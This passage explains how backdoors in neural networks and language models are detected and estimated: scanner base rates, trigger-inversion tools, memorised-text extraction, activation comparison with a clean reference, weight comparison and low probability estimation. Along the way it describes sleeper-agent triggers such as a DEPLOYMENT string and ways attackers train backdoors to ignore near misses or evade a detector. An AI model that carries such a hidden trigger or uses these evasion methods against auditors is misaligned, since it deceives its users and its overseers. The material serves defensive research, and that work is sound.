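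The 1% is only an example, and other fields have no single figure. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) explains that acceptable risk varies by industry. According to *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a compilation of such limits, the electronics standard IEC 61508 limits systems in continuous use to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, depending on the safety level. If a service with two billion queries a day counted as one such system, the strictest level would require *p* to be below about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ per query.

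The choice of tolerance can determine whether a model passes. If real prompts were random tokens, the passphrase would have about a 0.6% chance of appearing by accident in a year at two billion queries a day. That probability would pass the 1% test but fail the strictest electronics standard by a factor of almost 70.

### When someone supplies the trigger

None of these limits protects against an attacker, who can put the trigger in the first prompt. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives two reasons to care about very rare events: a model may receive far more inputs in deployment than in training, and events that were rare in training may become common, for example because an adversary chooses the inputs. The target of 10⁻¹¹ accounts only for the larger number of inputs.

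*Where did D go?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the accuracy target in *Competing with sampling* for fixing the input distribution in advance. In one of its examples, an attacker knows that deployed sensors report four significant figures, while those on the test platform report three. A perfect estimator would correctly report that a backdoor needing the fourth figure has a density of zero under the test distribution, even though the backdoor could activate in deployment.

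A footnote by the Alignment Research Center calls accuracy in every context "too much to ask for", because a context could contain an arbitrary computer program about which the explanation of the network would hold no information. The essay also takes this footnote as an admission that the center's estimator can't handle signals chosen by an attacker. The footnote's point is narrower, though it does leave the problem of such signals unsolved.

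One response is to estimate *p* under a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input anyone might send. The Alignment Research Center suggests this for models that behave well only when they appear to be in training. This requires extreme accuracy. If prompts are 1,000 tokens long and each token is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, a backdoor that responds to exactly one prompt has a density of 50,000⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹. To exclude every possible trigger, a verifier would have to show that *p* is smaller than that, which means showing that it is zero.

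The other property from the first part of the discussion, that no single pattern forces the target output on most inputs, needs much less precision. A verifier who has a candidate pattern only needs to know whether its success rate is above a threshold such as 90%. Hwang and Seok calculate what this costs for a search that draws patterns at random. Let *ρ* be the share of patterns that work, let *η* be the smallest gap between any pattern's success rate and the threshold, and let *δ* be the accepted chance of failure. The search then needs

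*L* = ln(2/*δ*)/*ρ* patterns, with ln(4*L*/*δ*)/(2*η*²) inputs for each.

If one pattern in 1,000 works, the gap is five percentage points and the accepted chance of failure is 5%, the search draws 3,689 patterns and tests each on about 2,520 inputs, for a total of 9.3 million queries. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of inputs per pattern, and without a minimum gap the formula gives no finite number. The *p*/2 condition no longer applies because the success rates are large. The small quantity is now *ρ*, the fraction of patterns that work, and random search still cannot feasibly find a trigger that only one pattern in 10¹⁴ can activate.

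### Upper bounds on the density

A verifier may not need to estimate *p* if it can prove an upper bound *u* on it. If *u* is below the tolerance, the network passes, whatever the exact value of *p*.

A bound can be correct but useless, such as the bound that *p* is at most 1, which holds for every network. The limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ from a million clean tests is 300,000 times too loose for a tolerance of 10⁻¹¹. A network with no backdoor would get the same limit, so a high upper bound is not evidence of a backdoor. A sound verifier with a bound this loose must return "unknown".

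An upper bound that is never more than *a* above the true value can distinguish a clean network from a backdoored one if *a* is less than *p*. An ordinary estimate can be off by only half as much, because its error can go in either direction. For the passphrase, the upper bound would have to be within 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the true value. Any lower bound above zero proves that the bad output can occur, but a lower bound of zero is consistent with either kind of network.

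An estimate can't replace an upper bound, even if it is accurate on average, because it may be too low. The main forecasting method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk of the worst query in 34% of cases, and the simpler method they compared it with did so in 72%. They warn that underestimates give developers a false sense of security.

### Checking many models

A company or a public repository may want to check thousands of networks, most of them clean. Take a scanner that detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and let one model in 1,000 have a backdoor. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any scanner. Out of 100,000 models:

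| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or 1.9%, have a backdoor. Detecting every backdoored model would raise that share to just under 2%, since almost all the flags come from clean models. For half of the flagged models to be backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%.

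The scanner is still informative. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 19, and only about one in 19,000 unflagged models has a backdoor. If a second scanner with the same error rates were applied to the flagged models, and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, about 27% of the models it flagged would have backdoors. The mistakes may well not be independent, because a natural weakness that behaves like a planted trigger could set off both scanners.

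Overall accuracy is as misleading for scanners as it is for networks. The scanner in the table gives the right answer for 95% of models, while a program that called every model clean would be right 99.9% of the time. Averaging over networks can also obscure failures in methods that estimate probabilities. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an estimator for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks of fully connected layers. The estimator is more efficient than random sampling, but its guarantee covers additive error averaged over random weights. This allows large errors on a small share of networks, which could include backdoored ones because an attacker doesn't choose weights at random.

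Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires testing many clean models. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner flags fewer than one clean model in 1,000, a developer has to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm (the rule of three).

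## Can a search find the trigger faster than random testing?

Many scanners try a candidate trigger, measure the network's response, and use that response to choose the next candidate. Whether a failed candidate helps locate a working one depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor and how much of the network the searcher can see.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is an early trigger-inversion scanner for image classifiers, and researchers still compare new scanners with it. It exploits how little of an image an attacker must change to trigger a backdoor. Making a clean digit classifier label every image a seven would require changing a large part of each image, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor that targets seven. The smallest pattern that forces the target label should therefore be much smaller than the smallest patterns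 that force other labels.

The scanner needs the weights and a set of clean images. It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Stamping an image *x* produces

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ,

so a pixel keeps its colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. For a given target label *t*, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

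loss(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + *λ*|*m*|

over the clean images. The loss measures how far the network *f* is from answering *t*. The term |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The program adjusts *λ* during the search so that the trigger still forces the label *t* on more than 99% of the images.

The scanner repeats this for every label and then checks whether any resulting trigger is abnormally small. It flags a label if its trigger is smaller than the median by more than twice the typical spread in trigger sizes. If the median were 100 pixels and the spread 20, a 12-pixel trigger would be 4.4 spreads below the median, so the scanner would flag its label.

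Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had a label more than three units below the median, while no label in the clean versions reached two. The scanner also flagged labels that had no backdoor, including 23 of the 1,283 labels in a face recogniser. Wang and colleagues regard these as unusually vulnerable labels, but chance may also play a part. If the trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 labels would fall at least two units below the median.

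The search took about 15 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for this face recogniser. Stopping each search early, then finishing it only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample for comparison, reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

### What gradients add

When a trigger is sparse, a random test nearly always returns the ordinary label, which doesn't show the searcher how to get closer to the trigger. A searcher with the weights can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each value in the mask and the pattern. One backward pass produces all these rates and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. For a 28 × 28 grey image, the mask and pattern together have 1,568 values, so estimating the rates by changing one value at a time would take 1,568 extra runs per image at every step of the search.

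The gradient is useful before any candidate trigger works. Raising the target label's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% doesn't change any predicted labels, but it shows which way to adjust the candidate. Random testing could try only a negligible share of the possible patterns, since a 4 × 4 patch with 256 brightness levels per pixel has 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of them. In the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the target label's rank by trigger size settled after about 12 iterations of the gradient search.

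### The target is larger than the planted trigger

A gradient helps only if the network responds to candidates that are not yet right. Networks with trained backdoors often do, because they learn to respond to more than the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues compared the triggers they recovered with the ones the attackers had used:

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
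|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

Sizes are sums of mask values, so they can be fractional. The recovered triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, about as often as the planted ones. In the last two networks, the recovered trigger appeared in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the original. In 2026, Abad and colleagues also found alternative patterns that activated a backdoor without resembling its trigger.

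A likely reason is that the attacker's training examples contain either the whole trigger or none of it. Such training doesn't discourage the network from responding to part of the trigger, or to another pattern that has the same effect on its inner layers. The searcher therefore needs to find only one of a larger set of patterns, which increases *ρ* (the share of patterns that work) in the earlier formula for random search. Because the network may respond to part of the trigger, a partly successful candidate can also lead the search towards a fully successful one.

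Text backdoors can also respond to strings very different from the intended trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to respond to the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. For one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, their search returned a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question. This string set off the backdoor on every test prompt, although it was only 7% similar to the real trigger, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

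### When near misses do nothing

If the output is exactly the same for every wrong candidate, the gradient is zero, and the query bounds for exact-match triggers apply to a searcher who sees only outputs. Attackers can approximate this by training the network to ignore near misses, as the failed searches against BELT+ showed.

Someone who has the network's weights may have other evidence, because the network still has to compute whether the trigger is present. Cryptographic constructions can hide even this computation under certain assumptions, but ordinary training may leave traces of it, and several scanners for language models look for them.

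### Searching without the weights

Without the weights, a searcher cannot compute gradients directly, but class probabilities can partly replace them. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) is a scanner for image classifiers that needs only these probabilities and a few clean images. For each stamped image, it takes the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. If this margin is *d*, the image's score is

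1/(1 + e^(−*λd*)),

where *λ* is a smoothing parameter, unrelated to the size penalty in Neural Cleanse. The average score over the images approximates the attack success rate but changes smoothly. With *λ* = 10, for example, raising the margin from −0.4 to −0.1 increases an image's score from 0.02 to 0.27, although the predicted label stays the same. A searcher who sees only labels would count both attempts as failures. As *λ* grows, the score turns into a simple count of labels, and Popovic and colleagues found that detection became much worse.

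The search uses simulated annealing. It starts from a random trigger and at each step makes a small random change, such as a new pixel value, position or shape. It keeps every change that raises the score. Early on, it also keeps many changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck at a trigger that scores higher than similar triggers but isn't the best overall. As the search continues, it keeps fewer changes that lower the score.

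In the experiments, 10,000 steps with 32 images were enough for the search, or roughly 320,000 image evaluations per label. This took about a minute or less per label on one graphics processor. Testing 10,000 random patterns would have a 95% chance of finding a working trigger only if at least one pattern in 3,300 worked.

Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that simulated annealing eventually reaches the best solution, but those proofs don't show that 10,000 steps are enough. If every wrong trigger gets the same score, annealing moves at random.

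Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on 2,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeBackdoor reached 1 for triggers blended into the whole image, and for patches on three of the four image collections. On the fourth, handwritten digits, its AUROC for patches was 0.9. Some of the digit patches were 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, large enough to redraw the digit, so the search also found "triggers" in clean models. Many of these turned other digits into eights. They are natural weaknesses of the kind that IARPA's separate TrojAI programme also reported.

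DeBackdoor did better than all 39 entries in the competition. The best entry used weight analysis, one of the two main approaches in TrojAI. Its creators trained a classifier on the parameters of 1,000 clean and backdoored models to tell the two kinds apart. Such a classifier needs no trigger, but it may fail on a suspect model that differs from those it was trained on.

Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor differ most on triggers that work only on images of one class. When a patch worked on images of any class, both detected every backdoored traffic-sign classifier. When the patch affected only one class of sign, Neural Cleanse detected 21% of backdoored models and DeBackdoor detected 100%. DeBackdoor can handle this case by searching with images from one class at a time. It was less reliable for colour filters that affected only one class, detecting 74% of backdoored models with a false-alarm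 rate of 4%. Most of the figures for competing scanners come from an earlier paper, so the scanners were not all rerun under identical conditions.

A buyer can't work out from a perfect AUROC where to set the threshold. In one experiment, the backdoor responded to faint noise adapted to each image, and DeBackdoor again reached an AUROC of 1. The backdoored classifiers of small colour photographs scored 75% on average, and the clean ones scored 16%. A threshold of 95%, which Popovic and colleagues treat as standard, would miss most or all models near the backdoored average. A buyer with one suspect model and no others to compare it with might not know to set a lower threshold.

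The scanner also needs a template for each general kind of trigger, such as a patch, a filter or a warping of the image. Popovic and colleagues compare the scanner to antivirus software and acknowledge that it may miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a template for it.

### Recovering triggers from memorised text

The number of possible text triggers grows much faster with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft greatly reduce the number of candidates to test by getting the model to output text it has memorised from its training data. Their scanner has four steps.

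1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model write the message itself. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor. In the main experiment, the trigger appeared in between 54% and 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family.

2. It groups the outputs by the short strings they share, joins overlapping strings into longer fragments, and keeps the fragments from the largest group.

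3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then scores the model's response and keeps the ten best candidates.

4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour on further prompts.

The score in the third step combines three signals. The first is attention, which measures how strongly each token influences the processing of later tokens. When the trigger is present, attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger is low, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and falls when the backdoor forces a fixed reply. The third is the probability of the reply the model would have given without the candidate, which drops sharply if the candidate works. For fixed replies, entropy has a weight of 0.6 and the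 other two signals have 0.2 each. Computing all three takes only ordinary runs of the model, without gradients, although reading attention requires access to the model's internal values.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 had a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hateful sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). The other six had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

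The search missed the trigger in five fixed-reply models, either because the fragments did not contain it or because it was not among the ten best candidates. For some of these models, the top candidate was part of the hateful sentence, which the model had also memorised.

The team compared the scanner with two other methods on the fixed-reply backdoor. BAIT reconstructs the target output from next-token probabilities. ICLScan needs only the model's replies. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, on the theory that backdoored models are more susceptible to this.

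| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan needs the least access but the most prior knowledge. It detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact target sentence. BAIT doesn't need the sentence in advance, but it assumes that the target is fixed, and its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary.

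Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 13 trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%, far above the one in 1,000 that screening a large repository of mostly clean models would require.

The test models may also have been unusually easy to scan because they had so many chances to memorise the trigger. For the fixed-reply backdoor, the trigger appeared in about 1,300 training examples, half of the total. It is unclear whether models also leak a trigger learned from as few as 250 poisoned documents, as in the study by Souly and colleagues. In the Harry Potter experiment described earlier, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, the same extraction method found almost nothing.

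The last step also depends on what the scanner measures. A test for near-identical replies can detect any fixed output, but detecting insecure code required a dedicated code-analysis tool and different weights in the score. Another open-ended behaviour would need another test.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that the method works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs. It says the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

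### Comparing a model's activity with a clean reference

An input that nearly matches the trigger may change the activity inside the network even if it leaves the output unchanged. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses this to search for inputs close to the trigger. The researchers take a public reference model, which they assume is clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are very unlikely to contain a sparse trigger, the reference learns how the suspect processes ordinary text but not what it does when the trigger appears. A rarer trigger is harder to find by random testing, but it helps this method because it is less likely to be in the training prompts.

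The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure how far their activations still differ. For a prompt *x*, one version of the score is

*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(*r*ₗ, *a*ₗ)),

where *r*ₗ and *a*ₗ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer *l*, and the sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so identical activations give a score of zero. The measurement uses the last token of the prompt, and neither model has to write a reply.

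The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of which they had trained. The training data for those four included near misses of the trigger, on which the model had to behave normally. The table gives results for six of the eight models as *z*-scores, the number of standard deviations by which the average score exceeds that of ordinary prompts.

| What sets off the backdoor | *z*-score with trigger | *z*-score for near misses |
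|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure of acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal official asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The DEPLOYMENT string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| An arbitrary string at the end of the prompt | 65 | 8.2 |

Every trigger stands out clearly, but near misses matter more because a searcher does not yet have the trigger. Some near misses score far above normal, while those for racist prompts and emotional distress score well within the normal range.

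To simulate an audit, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday and sensitive subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a *z*-score of 6.1, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series had a *z*-score of 2.7. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but their themes together suggest the trigger. An auditor could read the highest-scoring groups, write new prompts that combine their themes, and test those prompts. The researchers propose automating this loop with a language model but did not evaluate the automated version.

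In the eight backdoored models, groups related to the trigger tended to rank near the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. However, the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. Specifying these groups probably made the search easier than it would be for an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger.

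The ranking alone doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor, because about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%, even when the suspect model is clean. Somebody has to decide whether the leading groups share a theme and then find an input that activates the backdoor. Ordinary training can also produce differences. For example, two models that learned separately to refuse harmful requests may process them differently even if nobody has tampered with either model.

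An arbitrary string is the hardest trigger to find, because it has no related subjects for an auditor to explore. The high score of 65 in the table came from prompts that already contained the string, and the researchers don't expect their method to find such a trigger from general prompts. The method may still show that something is wrong. In models that stopped refusing harmful requests when given a secret string, differences from the reference were concentrated on such requests even without the string.

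The researchers also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. The group of ordinary Harry Potter questions fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then fired on at most 48% of the prompts that should have activated it. They tried this on only one backdoor and describe the result as preliminary. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and every scan requires fine-tuning a reference model of similar size.

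The method can also help a search based on memorised text. Among the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model produced without a prompt, the only one about Harry Potter had the second-highest score.

### Comparing the weights with the original

A buyer who has the original weights can look for changes without searching for a trigger. The amount of computation depends on the number of weights, not on *p*. Comparing two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 billion subtractions, whereas testing every possible three-token passphrase takes 1.25 × 10¹⁴ runs of the model.

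In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that changing a very small part of a language model can create a backdoor that standard safety evaluations miss. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* quotes one of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights. He adds that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

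If the supplier says the model is unchanged, the comparison is simple because any difference contradicts the claim. A cryptographic signature can show that the model is unchanged without a second copy of the weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend such signatures in a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They point out that testing can show only how a model file behaves, not what the file is.

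Fine-tuned models are harder to check because nearly all their weights may differ from the original. Microsoft advises looking at how the changes are distributed. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to change many weights slightly, while a planted edit tends to make large changes to a few groups of weights. This check can expose small edits, but it may miss a backdoor that the attacker created by fine-tuning, as in many of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned. Those changes could be as widespread as the ones from honest training.

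Microsoft also reports that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits when asked to inspect the weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He adds that finding experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would find edits an attacker designed to evade them.

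A buyer may not know which original to use. Documentation in public repositories can be false, and a model its supplier says was trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a program that checks whether two models have a common origin. The program first compares their architectures. If that is inconclusive, it compares features of the weights that usually survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relationships between token embeddings. A match identifies a possible reference model, but it doesn't show that either model is free of backdoors.

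The comparison can't detect a backdoor that is already in the original weights. If an attacker had poisoned the developer's own training data, an exact copy of those weights would contain the backdoor and still pass every check.

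## Can the probability of a rare trigger be computed without sampling it?

A buyer who has no clean copy of the weights and has found no trigger can still try to calculate how often the network produces the bad output. Researchers call this task low probability estimation. The goal is to estimate the probability of a bad output, written earlier as

Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], for *x* drawn from *D*,

when this probability is too small to show up in any affordable sample.

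### Multiplying probabilities

Suppose a network produces the bad output only when *k* input bits are all 1, and each bit is set by a separate fair coin toss. The probability of that output is 1/2 multiplied by itself *k* times, or 2⁻ᵏ. With 47 bits this is 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, close to the density of the three-token passphrase. Random testing would need more than 100 trillion inputs on average to produce the output once, but someone who can read the rule from the weights can compute its probability with a few dozen multiplications.

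The same approach works if the individual probabilities have to be measured. In an example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and their product is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing all three conditions at once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Three million is a bare minimum, since by the earlier formula, measuring each probability to within 10% would take about 100 million samples, which is still feasible.

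Multiplication gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If an event *A* has probability 1/2, so does "not *A*", and multiplying gives 1/4 for "*A* and not *A*", which can never happen. Multiplying can also give too low a probability. If the 47 bits were all copies of a single coin toss, the product would still be 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the true probability would be one half. An estimator therefore has to account for which parts of the network depend on the same inputs.

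### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton compared four estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that a chosen token was the model's top next-token prediction. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, snippets of Python code and random Spanish tokens. For most of these, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

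They measured the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each method a budget of roughly 65,536 runs. With that budget, plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero. The measured probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, which would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event more common and corrects for the change. If an input has probability *P*(*x*) under the original distribution and *Q*(*x*) under the new one, each hit counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) instead of 1. For the passphrase, a sampler might independently put the right token in each of the three positions half the time. One input in eight would then set off the backdoor, and each hit would count as 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The average over all inputs is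 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is the correct density.

It is difficult to find a suitable distribution without already knowing the passphrase. Wu and Hilton's first method uses gradients to estimate how much each token in each position raises the target's score, and makes the tokens that raise it most more likely. It updates these estimates after every batch of inputs. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss cases where two tokens matter only in combination. The second method takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk spend more time on inputs where the target's score is high.

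The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a probability distribution to its internal values or scores, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. The simpler method, Gaussian logit difference, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates how often the gap would close.

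Quadratic logit decomposition takes the activations just before the model computes its scores and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial samples that would make the target the top prediction. Sorting makes it possible to count them without checking every combination.

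The table gives the average of the ratio-based penalty described earlier, where lower is better. The "best constant" gives the same answer for every token and represents plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
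| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them. Its results varied widely on the four-layer model, from 0.55 to 2.30 across the eight input distributions.

Even the best average for that model, 1.48, is slightly worse than the penalty for an estimate ten times too high. Wu and Hilton also improved these scores by rescaling each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A verifier looking for one unknown backdoor would have no such probabilities to fit the formula to.

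Despite its lead, importance sampling has a serious weakness with sparse triggers, because it has to find inputs that produce the bad output. If it finds none, it estimates their probability as zero. A backdoor that isn't activated by near misses would defeat it, just as it would defeat an ordinary search.

Activation extrapolation doesn't need an input that produces the rare output. In the best case for quadratic logit decomposition, both parts of the activations contribute equally to that output, and the number of samples needed falls from about 1/*p* to about 1/√*p*, which would be 11 million for the passphrase. If one part alone determines the output, the method saves no samples. In practice, extra samples helped only up to a point, and the method performed worse than importance sampling because the two parts were not truly independent.

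Wu and Hilton illustrate the potential advantage with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. This estimate can be wrong if an attacker chose the hash. Suppose the inputs have 128 bits, and an attacker picks one, computes its hash and makes the backdoor fire on that hash. The probability that a random input triggers the backdoor is then at least 2⁻¹²⁸, but treating the hash as random still gives 2⁻²⁵⁶.

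The experiment covered only inputs with independent tokens and outputs of a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a bad token, and that the outputs of real concern are long texts or sequences of actions. But the yes-or-no test can be more general, such as using another language model to judge whether a piece of code contains a bug.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

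Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, estimates rare failures in full-length answers. It needs a second version of the model in which the failure is common. Its developers used Qwen 3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and a version of it altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. At each token they mixed the two models' scores:

mixed score = *α* × original score + (1 − *α*) × altered score.

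At *α* = 0 the mixture behaves like the altered model, and at *α* = 1 like the original. The developers measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request at values of *α* where compliance was still fairly common. The logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as *α* rose, so they extended the line to *α* = 1. For example, rates of 10% at *α* = 0.6 and 1% at *α* = 0.7 would give an estimate of 0.001% for the original model.

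The method was tested on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of these requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched the accuracy of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and did better than importance sampling.

This method doesn't help with a secret trigger. It deals with rare bad responses to a known prompt, whereas a backdoor may respond reliably to a prompt that nobody has tried. Even in a model altered to stop refusing requests, the backdoor fires only when the prompt contains the passphrase. On other prompts, the rate would be zero for every mixture, so there would be no trend to extrapolate. The method may also underestimate ordinary failures if the original model fails in ways that the altered one does not.

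### The matching sampling principle

ARC's longer-term aim is to replace sampling with calculation from the network's structure. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction to this work, compares the network to a four-digit combination lock, which has 10,000 possible combinations. It likens knowledge of the network's structure to an X-ray of the lock. If the X-ray shows that the first digit must be 8, only 1,000 combinations remain.

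The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that using a network's structure can always work at least as well as random sampling. Under this conjecture, every network architecture has an estimator that meets the accuracy target described earlier for any setting of the weights, in no more time than sampling would take. The estimator must be given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights and need not be readable by humans.

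The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means the estimator may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, a network might map *n* bits to 0 or 1, with an explanation that suggests an average output of 0. If 100 test inputs all give 1, random sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest.

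The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues for the principle with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. The gap may arise because different parts of the circuit share inputs, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, in which case the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. ARC expects every discrepancy too large to be chance to have a structural reason, but it has not proved this.

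An explanation could satisfy the principle trivially by stating the answer. To prevent this, the full version gives the network a second input, called the context, which is chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts, and a short explanation cannot list a separate answer for each one.

An explanation is also of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore proposes a stronger version in which a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as the training. This would roughly double the compute needed for training.

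### How cumulant propagation works

According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the team moved from language models to simpler networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimator for multilayer perceptrons of this kind. (Gabriel Wu, who co-wrote the earlier paper with Hilton, is a different researcher.) The estimator uses the weights of a particular network to calculate its average output over random inputs, without running any inputs through the network.

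The method describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how much values vary and how much they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for an exact bell curve, so they measure departures from one. The calculation has four steps.

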